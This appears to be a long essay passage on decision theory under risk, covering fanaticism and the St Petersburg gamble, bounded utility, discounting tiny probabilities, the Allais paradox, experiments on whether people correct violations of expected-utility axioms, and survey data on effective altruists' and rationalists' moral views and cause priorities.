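Gambles with infinitely many possible payoffs cause problems for a fanatic. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays 2 units of utility, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite, so the gamble is better than any payoff it can produce. A fanatic who won a million units from one St Petersburg gamble would trade them for a fresh one, and she knew beforehand that she would want to trade whatever she won. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory either leads to this or breaks an even more basic rule, that an option is at least as good overall if its result is at least as good no matter what happens.

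The same gamble also makes a fanatic violate continuity. Any chance of playing it, however small, has infinite expected utility, so no lottery between the gamble and nothing is exactly as good as a modest payoff. The axioms therefore count against fanaticism if they must also cover gambles with infinitely many payoffs.

Beckstead and Thomas add that a fanatic will prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. They imagine that our descendants can spend their resources either on a utopia or on research into producing infinite value, which the descendants rightly suspect is impossible. If the descendants were fanatics, they would probably put nearly everything into the research and continue even as the evidence against it mounted, because they could never be completely certain it would fail.

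### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism anyway. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. If the research succeeded and the universe had the right structure, which it probably doesn't, those computers might support infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is better, however small its chance of success.

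He gives little weight to the feeling that this must be wrong, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were equally willing to convict whether the fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are good reason to distrust intuitions about small probabilities, but they cannot show that the fanatic's answer is right.

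Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism do not assume that expected value is the correct rule. One starts from the principle that multiplying all the payoffs in a choice by the same amount should not change which option is better. If a certain gain of 1 unit of value is better than a 90 per cent chance of 2, then a certain gain of 1,000 should be better than a 90 per cent chance of 2,000. Wilkinson shows that someone who keeps this principle but rejects fanaticism must accept an abrupt jump between two probabilities, which can be as close together as one likes. No gain at the lower probability, however large, is better than even a trivial gain at the higher one.

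The argument's weak point is its principle about scale. A person with logarithmic utility for money can refuse a bet that she would accept at a tenth of the stakes, and few people would call this foolish. Wilkinson replies that money matters only for what it buys, whereas an extra unit of moral value is always worth one more unit. The claim about moral value is true by definition, but someone could accept it and still want to be more careful when more moral value is at stake.

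### A limit on utility

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to adopt a utility function with an upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas describe someone with such a function, for whom ten billion extra years of happy life would come very close to the limit. A coin toss will give her those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. She can exchange it for a toss that gives her 10^80 extra happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. She refuses, because the added second of misery matters more to her than all the added years of happiness.

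A limit on value may be tolerable for the length of one person's life, since more time could eventually add little. It is harder to accept for suffering, because further years of agony would eventually add almost nothing to how bad things are. It is also awkward for saving lives. If the total value of the world has a limit, the importance of helping people today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson objects that donors should not need to learn about ancient Egypt to decide how to give.

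Even with a limit on utility, maximizing expected utility can favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that the past was also wonderful, although they can't rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide its horrors. If the records are accurate, the world is already close to the limit, so a policy that benefits everyone adds almost nothing. A policy that benefits only a few people, and only if the records were falsified, may have higher expected utility, because in that case the world is far from the limit.

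If a person has several goals and her overall utility is a weighted sum of her utilities for each, as in Harsanyi's theorem, then it has no limit if any one of those utilities has no limit. Suppose the teacher's utilities for family and painting level off, but her utility for patients treated keeps growing in proportion to their number. However little weight she gives to patients, a tiny chance of treating enough of them will have higher expected utility than a guaranteed year at home.

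Beckstead and Thomas make this point about people who are unsure which moral theory is true. If such a person weighs theories by the same method and gives any credence to an unbounded one, she must be reckless. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman recommend following only the theory she finds most probable. This avoids the recklessness, but she no longer combines the theories into one utility function. The teacher would likewise have to limit every goal or give up the weighted sum.

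### Ignoring very small probabilities

A different remedy, which the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), is to treat very small probabilities as zero regardless of the stakes. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 10^30 values the St Petersburg gamble, with payoffs in dollars, at $99 instead of an infinite sum. Monton's main reason is that we live only once. Expected value may be a good guide for someone who can repeat a gamble until the wins and losses average out, but a person who takes a few long shots will probably lose them.

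Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people, so long shots can average out across them even if they don't within one life. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that if people considered a long series of moral decisions, all but the most risk-averse would want us to choose the option with the highest expected value each time. Both replies are weaker for gambles as unlikely to pay off as the devil's last ticket, since even if billions of people took such a gamble, almost certainly all of them would lose.

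The rule is also difficult to state. Ten more years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, so a person who ignored every improbable outcome would ignore the whole ten years. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. But a person who follows this rule with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 will still give up any certain good for a large enough prize with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000, which is hardly less fanatical. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise version of the rule leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

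This rule matters in practice to effective altruists because it affects which causes they support. The Worldview Investigations Team (WIT) at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement, built a tool that lets donors see how a portfolio of causes fares under several decision theories. WIT explains that a person may reasonably care about her chance of success as well as expected value. Suppose she can choose either a certain gain of 990 or a gamble with a 1-in-1,000 chance of gaining a million and otherwise a loss of 10. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, 990.01, but if she can take it only once, she will almost certainly lose 10.

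WIT also describes a case in which ignoring small probabilities would be disastrous. An asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, and a billion people can each fire a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If the chances are independent, the missiles together have a 63 per cent chance of success. But nobody will fire if everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million.

WIT therefore separates chances that a person knows from guesses about what the world is like. The missile's odds come from a model she trusts, so she should act on them. The odds that a mugger has magical powers reflect only her doubts, and her evidence is too coarse for her to distinguish one extremely small number from another. WIT finds rounding down to zero much easier to defend here. The distinction is useful, but coarse evidence does not by itself favour zero, because if she cannot tell one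 in a billion from zero, she may also be unable to tell it from one in 100 million.

### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to recover most of the sensible conclusions of expected value reasoning from a much weaker rule called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for at least one level it gives a better chance. Almost everyone accepts that we should not choose a dominated option.

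This rule can settle hard cases if we account for uncertainty about the rest of the world. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number. Considered alone, neither option dominates, because the first gives her a better chance of saving at least one life and the second a better chance of saving at least two. But if she cares about how good the world is as a whole, she has to add the value of everything she cannot affect, about which she is extremely uncertain. Saving one life helps the world reach a given level of value only if everything else leaves it less than one life short. The gamble succeeds only one time in a billion, but when it does, it can make up a much larger shortfall. If her uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble gives the better chance of reaching every level, and so it dominates.

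The uncertainty has to be very wide, with a good deal of probability on extreme values. Wilkinson's example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails. In the donor's case, a Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least a billion lives would be enough. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about how many planets are inhabited is enough to justify many gambles with odds of one in a billion, and probably much longer. If the odds are too long for the donor's level of uncertainty, she can refuse the gamble without violating stochastic dominance.

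The drawback is that her choice depends on her ignorance of unrelated facts. Suppose all her uncertainty concerns how well people lived in the Bronze Age cities of the Indus Valley. She prefers the gamble now, but she knows that if she studied those cities for years and learned the truth, she would no longer think the gamble better, whatever she found. Wilkinson uses this to argue that anyone who accepts stochastic dominance should also accept fanaticism, because then learning the truth would not change their mind.

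Thick tails also cause problems for expected value. A Cauchy distribution has no expected value, because its extreme values never average out. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence about humanity's future supports a distribution like this. If so, a person who relies on expected value alone cannot say any real option is better than any other.

### Where the specialists stand

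Philosophers who know these arguments well disagree widely about what follows from them. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and thinks we might as well accept expected value theory too. Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness, timidity and intransitivity all deeply unpalatable and leave the paradox unresolved. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that the arguments for fanaticism defeat only some of the views that reject it, and that fanatics face the remaining problems too. Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), arguing that decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational.

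Effective altruists are divided too. A *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, written for the movement's forum, reports that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism, the view that our actions today matter most for their effects on the far future. In one reply, they cite Wilkinson and suggest that perhaps we should be fanatical after all. *Against being fanatical* (Birnbaum, 2025) rejects fanaticism by appeal to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Funders that calculate expected value have already adopted practical limits, although the theoretical question remains unsettled.

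Philosophers disagree about which unwelcome consequence to accept, not about the arithmetic of the devil's trades. Academic philosophers have a professional reason to defend positions that nobody else has taken, so the published record may exaggerate their disagreement. Even so, careful reflection on the same arguments has not led them to one rule for risk. Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If that is right, reflection may never lead philosophers to one rule, because two people could agree on how good and how likely every outcome is, reason without error, and still choose differently.

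## Experiments that show people their own inconsistencies

The axioms of expected utility are meant to appeal to anyone who thinks them over. Researchers can test this by showing a person that her choices break an axiom and seeing whether she changes the choices, gives up the axiom or leaves the conflict unresolved. The best-known person to face this test was Leonard Savage, whose choices during a lunch broke one of his own axioms.

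### Savage's two answers

In May 1952, Savage attended a conference in Paris to present the theory that he later published in *The Foundations of Statistics*. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount how the economist Maurice Allais, who had come to criticize expected utility theory, asked him during a lunch break to make two imaginary choices. In the dollar figures that Savage later used, the first choice was between these gambles:

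- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain
- Gamble 2: a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing

The second choice was between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing
- Gamble 4: a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, otherwise nothing

The prizes would be about ten times larger in 2020 dollars. Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do, but no utility function can produce both answers. With the utility of winning nothing set at 0, the contradiction takes three lines:

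1. u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million) + 0.89 × u($500,000), because he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.
2. 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million), after subtracting 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides.
3. 0.10 × u($2.5 million) > 0.11 × u($500,000), because he preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

The second and third lines cannot both be true.

Savage admitted in his book that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his first answers. But he had also found a way to look at the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

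| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2.5 million | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Savage's choices therefore matter only if one of the first eleven tickets is drawn, and on those tickets Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 the same as Gamble 2. Both choices come down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of winning $2.5 million. He found that he would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". In 2008, Yudkowsky used the Allais paradox to teach his readers that this pattern of choices is inconsistent.

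Allais drew the opposite conclusion. Mongin argues in *The Allais paradox* that Allais intended the example as a claim about what a rational person would do, and that economists only later treated it as a finding about how people behave. Allais held that very prudent people, including some who knew probability theory, would choose Gambles 1 and 4. For them, the certainty of a fortune was a good reason to choose Gamble 1, but Gamble 3 offers no such certainty.

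### How Savage changed his mind

Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct Savage's correction step by step, using the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning. According to Broome, a person can reason from existing attitudes to a new one, but cannot remove an attitude by reasoning. Looking at the table, Savage found that he preferred the $500,000 on the first eleven tickets and was indifferent on the others. From these two attitudes he reasoned to a preference for Gamble 3 over Gamble 4.

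He now had two contradictory preferences. No further reasoning could remove the old one, but it faded anyway. Savage had described something similar. When he noticed that three of his preferences formed a circle and compared them, he found that at least one was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

It is less clear why Savage gave up his preference for Gamble 4 rather than the one that conflicted with it. Both preferences began as gut reactions, one to a list of probabilities and the other to a table of tickets. Savage had not misread anything at lunch, since Allais had told him every prize and probability. Dietrich and colleagues think he sided with the preference he formed while looking at the table because he approved of looking at gambles that way. This is unsurprising, because his own theory describes every choice with such a table. A person with no stake in the theory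 could follow each of his steps, notice the contradiction and give up the other preference instead. She might also find that her preference for Gamble 4 came back whenever she reread the original wording.

Savage gave an everyday example of such an error. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 to put a radio in it, and he concludes that he was wrong to be tempted. But he could just as well conclude that he should buy the radio even if he already owned the car. Two of his judgements conflict, as the teacher's did in her circle of plans, and the conflict alone doesn't determine which one he should change.

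### Arguing with the subjects

Savage's change of mind shows that one decision theorist could persuade himself to obey the sure-thing principle. The economist Itzhak Gilboa later proposed a test of rationality that applies to anyone. A person's behaviour is irrational for her if she wants to change it after someone explains the analysis to her, and rational for her if she doesn't.

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices that tempted them to break several axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), this work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. However, subjects discussing their errors face to face with an expert may change their answers out of politeness or embarrassment.

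In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a fairer test, in which people on both sides read an argument against their own choices. They gave 29 people Allais's two choices, with imaginary money, and 59 per cent gave the inconsistent pair of answers. Those subjects then read Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional Dr S. The others read a defence of the inconsistent answers, attributed to a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive than Dr S's.

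Twenty-nine people are too few to settle the question, and none of them had money at stake. Two economists at the University of Osnabrück therefore repeated the experiment online with 147 subjects and real payments, and published the results in 2024. In each of two problems, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever lottery a subject chose, so a subject who followed the sure-thing principle would take the riskier lottery both times or the safer one both times. Sixty subjects (41 per cent) broke the principle. Each subject then read an argument against her choices and chose again, and 61 subjects broke the principle the second time.

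The total stayed steady even though many subjects switched. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 switched to obeying it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 switched to breaking it after reading the case for Allais. Half of the 32 who switched to obeying it had originally made the reverse of the choices Allais defended, taking the risk in the first problem and playing safe in the second, and nobody has offered a good reason for doing that. Violations were split fairly evenly between the two patterns before the arguments, but afterward 50 subjects showed the pattern Allais defended and only 11 showed the reverse.

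People do seem to correct violations that have no argument in their favour. But the violation that Allais thought reasonable gained support. Of the subjects who had obeyed the principle, 31 switched to Allais's pair of choices, while 16 switched from that pair to obeying the principle. Each subject read only the case against their own answers, so some may have just followed the last argument they saw. If all of them had done this, the two arguments would have been equally effective, but Savage's converted 53 per cent of its readers and Allais's 36 per cent. A follow-up in 2025 again found that violations persist after subjects read the argument for the principle.

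### Showing people two answers side by side

An experimenter can also point out an inconsistency without arguing for either side. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments. They broke independence into six simpler axioms and showed the same investment in different ways. For example, one screen might show a gamble in two stages, and another might show the same gamble with the probabilities multiplied out. If a student's answers differed, she saw both on one screen and said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both cases or differently. She could then change one answer, both or neither.

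The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later became much more consistent. The share of cases in which they gave conflicting answers, out of those where this was possible, fell from 22.4 per cent at first to 8.4 per cent by the end. Circular preferences fell more steeply, from 38.1 per cent of possible cases to 5.3 per cent. These students spent about two hours on the task over the two sessions, longer than the subjects of any other experiment described here.

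The students may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues asked them to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. The students revised only 1.9 per cent of these, compared with 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs, so they were not changing their answers merely because someone had asked. But the check does not rule out that they wanted to look consistent, because students with that motive would have behaved in the same way.

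Reflection made no difference to how well the students followed one of the six axioms, which Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of background counterfactuals. It requires people, roughly, to ignore what would have happened to them if events had gone differently. This seems close to what Savage asked of himself when he set aside tickets 12 to 100. A person who has turned down a certain $500,000 and drawn ticket 1 knows that she could have been rich, which can make losing feel worse than in the second choice, where she would probably have won nothing anyway. The students were willing to multiply out probabilities and correct circular preferences, but they did not come to think that such comparisons were irrelevant.

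### Letting people choose their own rules

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter said what consistency required. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let subjects choose which rules to hold themselves to. They recruited 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, for sessions of about an hour. Each subject first looked at 18 rules, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for gambles, and decided for each rule whether to have the computer apply it for her or to make her own choices. If a subject accepted transitivity and picked A over B and B over C, for example, the computer would choose A over C for her.

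Six of the rules were real axioms, including transitivity and independence. Stochastic dominance required her to take the gamble with the better chance of reaching every level of winnings. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, if she picked A from A, B and C, she should still pick A when C was not on offer. Under branch independence, which is very close to the sure-thing principle, if two gambles had a part in common, making the same change to that part in both should not affect her choice. Consistency required her to choose the same way whenever she faced the same pair.

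Another six rules were the opposites of these. The opposite of transitivity, for example, would give her C over A. Nielsen and Rehbeck included them to find out how many people would accept any rule an experimenter showed them. The last six were meaningless and served only to make the pattern less obvious. Subjects accepted the real axioms about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites about 10 per cent of the time.

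Next, the subjects chose among gambles that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. They broke axioms they had accepted in 30 per cent of the relevant problems and axioms they had declined in 24 per cent, so accepting an axiom did not help people follow it. Finally, each subject saw every conflict between her choices and the axioms she had accepted, and could change her choices, drop the axiom, do both or do neither.

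| Axiom | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the few remaining cases, subjects changed both or made changes that did not remove the conflict. Across all six axioms, subjects changed their choices in 47 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 13 per cent. With the opposite rules, they changed their choices in 20 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 35 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations, though not necessarily all, are mistakes by the subjects' own standards.

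Their second experiment gives less support to independence. They recruited 500 people online and tested only independence and its opposite. When participants broke a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Some people will evidently change their choices to fit a rule they have accepted even when it makes no sense, and this may also explain the revisions in favour of independence.

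The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, which consists of puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence (36 per cent) as to drop it (17 per cent). Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 per cent of cases and dropped independence in 30 per cent. This is only a correlation, and solving trick questions is different from thinking hard about one's preferences. But if careful thought led people to independence, one would expect the higher scorers to be more attached to it, and they were less attached.

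### One axiom at a time

Other researchers soon cited the 2022 paper as evidence that violations of the axioms are mistakes. Of the 86 papers that made real use of it, 64 per cent cited it for that conclusion, according to a count by Bayle and colleagues. Bayle and colleagues therefore reanalysed the original data to check whether the result held for each axiom separately.

The original analysis had pooled all six axioms, although the experiment contained four problems for stochastic dominance and only one for branch independence. It had also treated every decision as independent, although each subject made many. Its main comparison used only 346 of the 1,870 decisions, because it covered only cases where someone had accepted a rule, broken it and then resolved the conflict. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated the share of violations each subject corrected by changing their choices, so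 someone who broke a rule in three problems and corrected two scored two thirds. They then compared the average score for each axiom with the average for its opposite.

Subjects corrected violations of an axiom clearly more often than violations of its opposite for only two axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives (about 71 per cent against 17 per cent) and transitivity. For independence, branch independence, stochastic dominance and consistency, the difference was too small or too uncertain to count, although the difference for branch independence does count under the original statistical method.

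These four failures differ in what they show. Only 5 per cent of subjects had accepted the opposite of consistency, which left almost nothing to compare consistency with. Subjects probably did regard their violations of consistency as mistakes, since they repaired 79 per cent of them and never dropped the axiom. The result for independence is more informative, because the online experiment produced hundreds of violations of both the axiom and its opposite, and people treated the two alike.

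Bayle and colleagues then ran their own experiment in March 2025, a 15-minute online session with 451 Americans. They tested independence of irrelevant alternatives, and altered the gambles so that each violation had only one obvious correction. Participants corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the axiom and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite. This confirms that people take the axiom more seriously than its opposite, but participants still left nearly four fifths of their violations of the axiom uncorrected. In this experiment 51 per cent of participants accepted the opposite rule, compared with 12 per cent in the original laboratory experiment, so many may not have understood the rules or may not have cared about them.

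Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct some violations and not others partly because of complexity. The tests of stochastic dominance, independence and branch independence all involved gambles whose prizes were themselves gambles, which people find hard to evaluate. A subject may accept one of these rules and then fail to see that she has broken it, even with the conflict shown on the screen.

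This explanation is convincing for stochastic dominance. Ninety per cent of the Ohio subjects accepted dominance, more than accepted any other axiom, yet they corrected fewer of their violations of it than of any other. They are unlikely to have decided on reflection that they wanted a worse chance of winning. But if complexity can hide a violation of dominance, it can also hide a violation of independence. So the reanalysis shows that people do not treat violations of independence as mistakes, but it does not show that they understand the axiom and reject it.

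### Violations that people stand by

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Herweg, Hippel and colleagues looked for people who understood an axiom and still rejected it. They ran 90-minute sessions with 349 people, mainly students, at the University of Bonn, and kept the three stages of the Ohio experiment. But they thought its design had made the axioms look better than they were, because a sensible rule seems more attractive next to a nonsensical one, and abstract diagrams don't show why anyone would want to break it. So they dropped the opposite rules and called each axiom a "choice assistant". They also let subjects revisit all their choices, including the consistent ones, and see every choice relevant to one axiom together.

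They also picked gambles in which a person might have a reason to break the axiom. One set of three, which tests transitivity, looks like this:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Gamble B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Gamble C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates discovering that she could have done much better can have circular preferences among three gambles, A, B and C. She chooses B over A because A might leave her with €5 when B would have given her €14. She chooses C over B because B might leave her with €3 when C would have given her €9. But she chooses A over C because C might leave her with €9 when A would have given her €24. She can give a reason for each choice, even though together they form a circle. When earlier researchers offered a version of these gambles to 100 people, 21 of them showed this circular pattern.

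Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the axiom and changed her choices to fit it. They counted it as intentional if she ended up declining the axiom and went on breaking it. They classed all other violations as unclear. The table gives the results for the 237 subjects in the main part of the experiment. The last two columns count subjects.

| Axiom | Accepted it at first | Broke it at least once | By mistake | Intentionally |
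|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 52% | 41 | 34 |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 11 | 30 |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 15 | 45 |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 6 | 58 |

Herweg and colleagues could interpret 240 cases in which subjects violated an axiom, and about 70 per cent of these were intentional. Twenty-six subjects never violated an axiom, 26 corrected all their violations and 55 stood by all of theirs. The other 130 corrected some violations and stood by others, or behaved in ways that were hard to interpret.

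The label "intentional" may be too generous. Breaking an axiom counted as a mistake only if the subject went back and changed her choices, but it counted as intentional if she just turned down the choice assistant at the start and left everything as it was. Most of the intentional cases fit this description, since only 29 per cent of them involved a change of mind about the assistant. Some of these subjects may have been tired, and others may have had nothing against the axiom but preferred to make their own choices. Herweg and colleagues doubt that tiredness explains the result, because subjects who broke an axiom intentionally changed their minds about it more often than those who did so by mistake, but this addresses only part of the concern.

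The results for consistency raise a similar doubt. In the main experiment, the two gambles that a subject had to treat alike paid the same prizes with the same probabilities, but on different tickets, so a person who feared regret might have had reason to treat them differently. Another 112 subjects saw a plainer display without tickets, in which the two problems were identical, yet 71 per cent of the interpretable violations still counted as intentional. It is hard to think of a principle that would lead someone to choose one gamble from a pair and then knowingly choose the other. More probably, these subjects liked both about equally or wanted a bit of each. Neither would show that they reject expected utility theory, which allows indifference.

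None of the 112 subjects who saw the plain display, with the prizes listed in order, violated stochastic dominance, compared with more than half of the subjects in the main experiment. This supports the view that most people who violate the axiom do so because they don't notice which gamble is better. However, 34 people in the main experiment kept their choice even after seeing what the axiom recommended.

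The result for branch independence is harder to explain away. Even among subjects who had accepted the axiom at first, about 63 per cent of the interpretable violations were intentional. Among all subjects shown the plain display, the figure was 87 per cent. Branch independence was also the axiom subjects were least likely to accept initially, and the one Allais attacked.

### Why the experiments disagree

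Much of the disagreement comes from what subjects saw before they committed themselves. In Ohio, 82 per cent accepted branch independence, compared with only 40 per cent in Bonn, whereas stochastic dominance was popular in both places. One explanation is that the opposite rules shown in Ohio made every real axiom look sensible by comparison. If so, the gap should be largest for an axiom that people have mixed feelings about, and it was. However, the two teams also drew and described the axioms differently, so nobody can yet say how much of the gap is due to the opposite rules. Because Herweg and colleagues left those rules out, they also cannot tell how many of their subjects would have accepted any assistant at all.

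The choice of whom to count matters nearly as much. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it, so their results exclude people who rejected the axiom from the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, to 13 per cent for stochastic dominance and roughly 45 per cent for transitivity and consistency. The restricted figure is more useful for studying what people do when they discover that they have broken a rule they accept, while the unrestricted figure also covers people who never accepted it.

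The two 2026 papers seem to contradict each other about transitivity because they used different gambles. In two of the three problems that tested it in Ohio, one gamble was clearly better than the others, so a subject whose choices formed a cycle had probably not been paying attention and was happy to correct them. The gambles in Bonn gave people a reason to choose in a cycle. Both findings can be true, because people correct cycles that result from carelessness, but some keep cycles that they can justify to themselves.

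Finally, whether people accept an axiom depends partly on whether they meet it as a general rule or in a particular case. Someone looking at coloured circles learns what an axiom says, but not what she would give up by following it, as she would from reading Allais's defence of his gambles. People accept independence much more often in the abstract, as 83 per cent of the Ohio subjects did, than in experiments that present the case against it. A supporter of the axiom could reply that vivid cases distort people's judgement. But Savage's own correction also depended on a concrete case, and he would probably not have made it without his table.

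### Which axioms people accept on reflection

Stochastic dominance has the firmest support, because people rarely violate it when they can see that they are doing so. They also tend to correct violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and to choose the same option when they face the same choice again, at least when they are not indifferent. Most people want their preferences to be transitive, and the Cornell students removed nearly all of their circular preferences. But about one in eight of the Bonn subjects kept a circular preference after seeing it, so not everyone who notices one wants to remove it.

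Reflection moves people towards some of the theory's axioms, but not towards independence. Explaining independence leaves the number of violations about the same, people revise their choices towards it no more readily than towards its opposite, and many of those who violate a closely related principle in the Bonn experiment stand by their choices. The Cornell results suggest that people object to one part of independence. They seem to accept that a two-stage gamble is worth the same as its one-stage equivalent, but not that they should ignore what they might otherwise have won. A person who accepts the other axioms but rejects independence can still rank every gamble, but she does not maximize expected utility.

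None of these experiments tested completeness, the axiom that Thornley disputes. Subjects had to pick one gamble or the other in every problem, and Benjamin and colleagues assumed that their students had complete preferences. The prizes were always money, at most $30 in Ohio and €60 in Bonn, so no one had to weigh one kind of good against another, as the teacher did with her family, her painting and her patients.

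The subjects were mostly students and online volunteers with no previous interest in the axioms. Most spent less than an hour and a half on the experiment, and only part of that time reconsidering their choices. Experiments like these can show what people do when they first learn that they are inconsistent, but not what they would do after years of trying to be consistent.

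## Surveys of effective altruists and rationalists

Many effective altruists and rationalists have known the arguments for the expected-utility axioms for years, and they answer regular surveys about what they believe and do. The EA Survey began in 2014, and volunteers have surveyed LessWrong readers on and off since 2009. If long reflection makes people more alike, the similarity could appear in how members make decisions, which goals they rank highest or what they do with their own money.

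Neither survey uses a random sample. Rethink Charity's 2019 EA Survey covers 2,513 people. It excludes about 360 respondents who rejected the movement's basic ideas or did not consider themselves effective altruists even loosely, so it leaves out anyone who had thought about the ideas and given them up. The number of respondents to the LessWrong survey fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 279 in 2024.

### Moral theories and attitudes to risk

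In the 2019 EA Survey, 80.7 per cent of respondents identified with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, most of them with its utilitarian form. In 2024, 62 per cent of LessWrong readers leaned towards consequentialism, 15 per cent towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 8 per cent towards deontology, which starts from duties.

A consequentialist can value several things and dislike risk. In 2024, EA Survey respondents on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they endorsed being roughly risk-neutral, even if that made them more likely to have no impact at all, and their answers clustered around the middle. They were a little more willing to support projects with a low probability of a large effect. They split into two camps over whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. The average answers to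 these questions had barely changed since 2022.

### Which causes come first

About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 survey. Some 35 per cent called the risks from AI a top priority, 30 per cent global health and poverty, and 21 per cent animal welfare. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* notes that at least half of respondents wanted every cause on the list to receive significant resources, including the least popular, mental health.

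Respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad categories, giving on average about 37 per cent to helping people in the near term, 35 per cent to the long-term future and 24 per cent to animals. Someone who wanted only to maximize welfare might divide a large budget the same way if each cause has diminishing returns, so this split does not prove that respondents have several ultimate goals. But individual answers varied widely, with a few people giving everything to one category, and people who shared one goal and the same evidence would not disagree this much.

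More engaged members lean towards the long term. Those who described themselves as highly engaged gave 38.9 per cent of resources to long-term causes and 29.6 per cent to near-term human causes, while less engaged members gave 29.7 per cent and 45.8 per cent respectively. Rethink Charity found in 2019 that 42 per cent of members reported switching their main cause since joining. Of these, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

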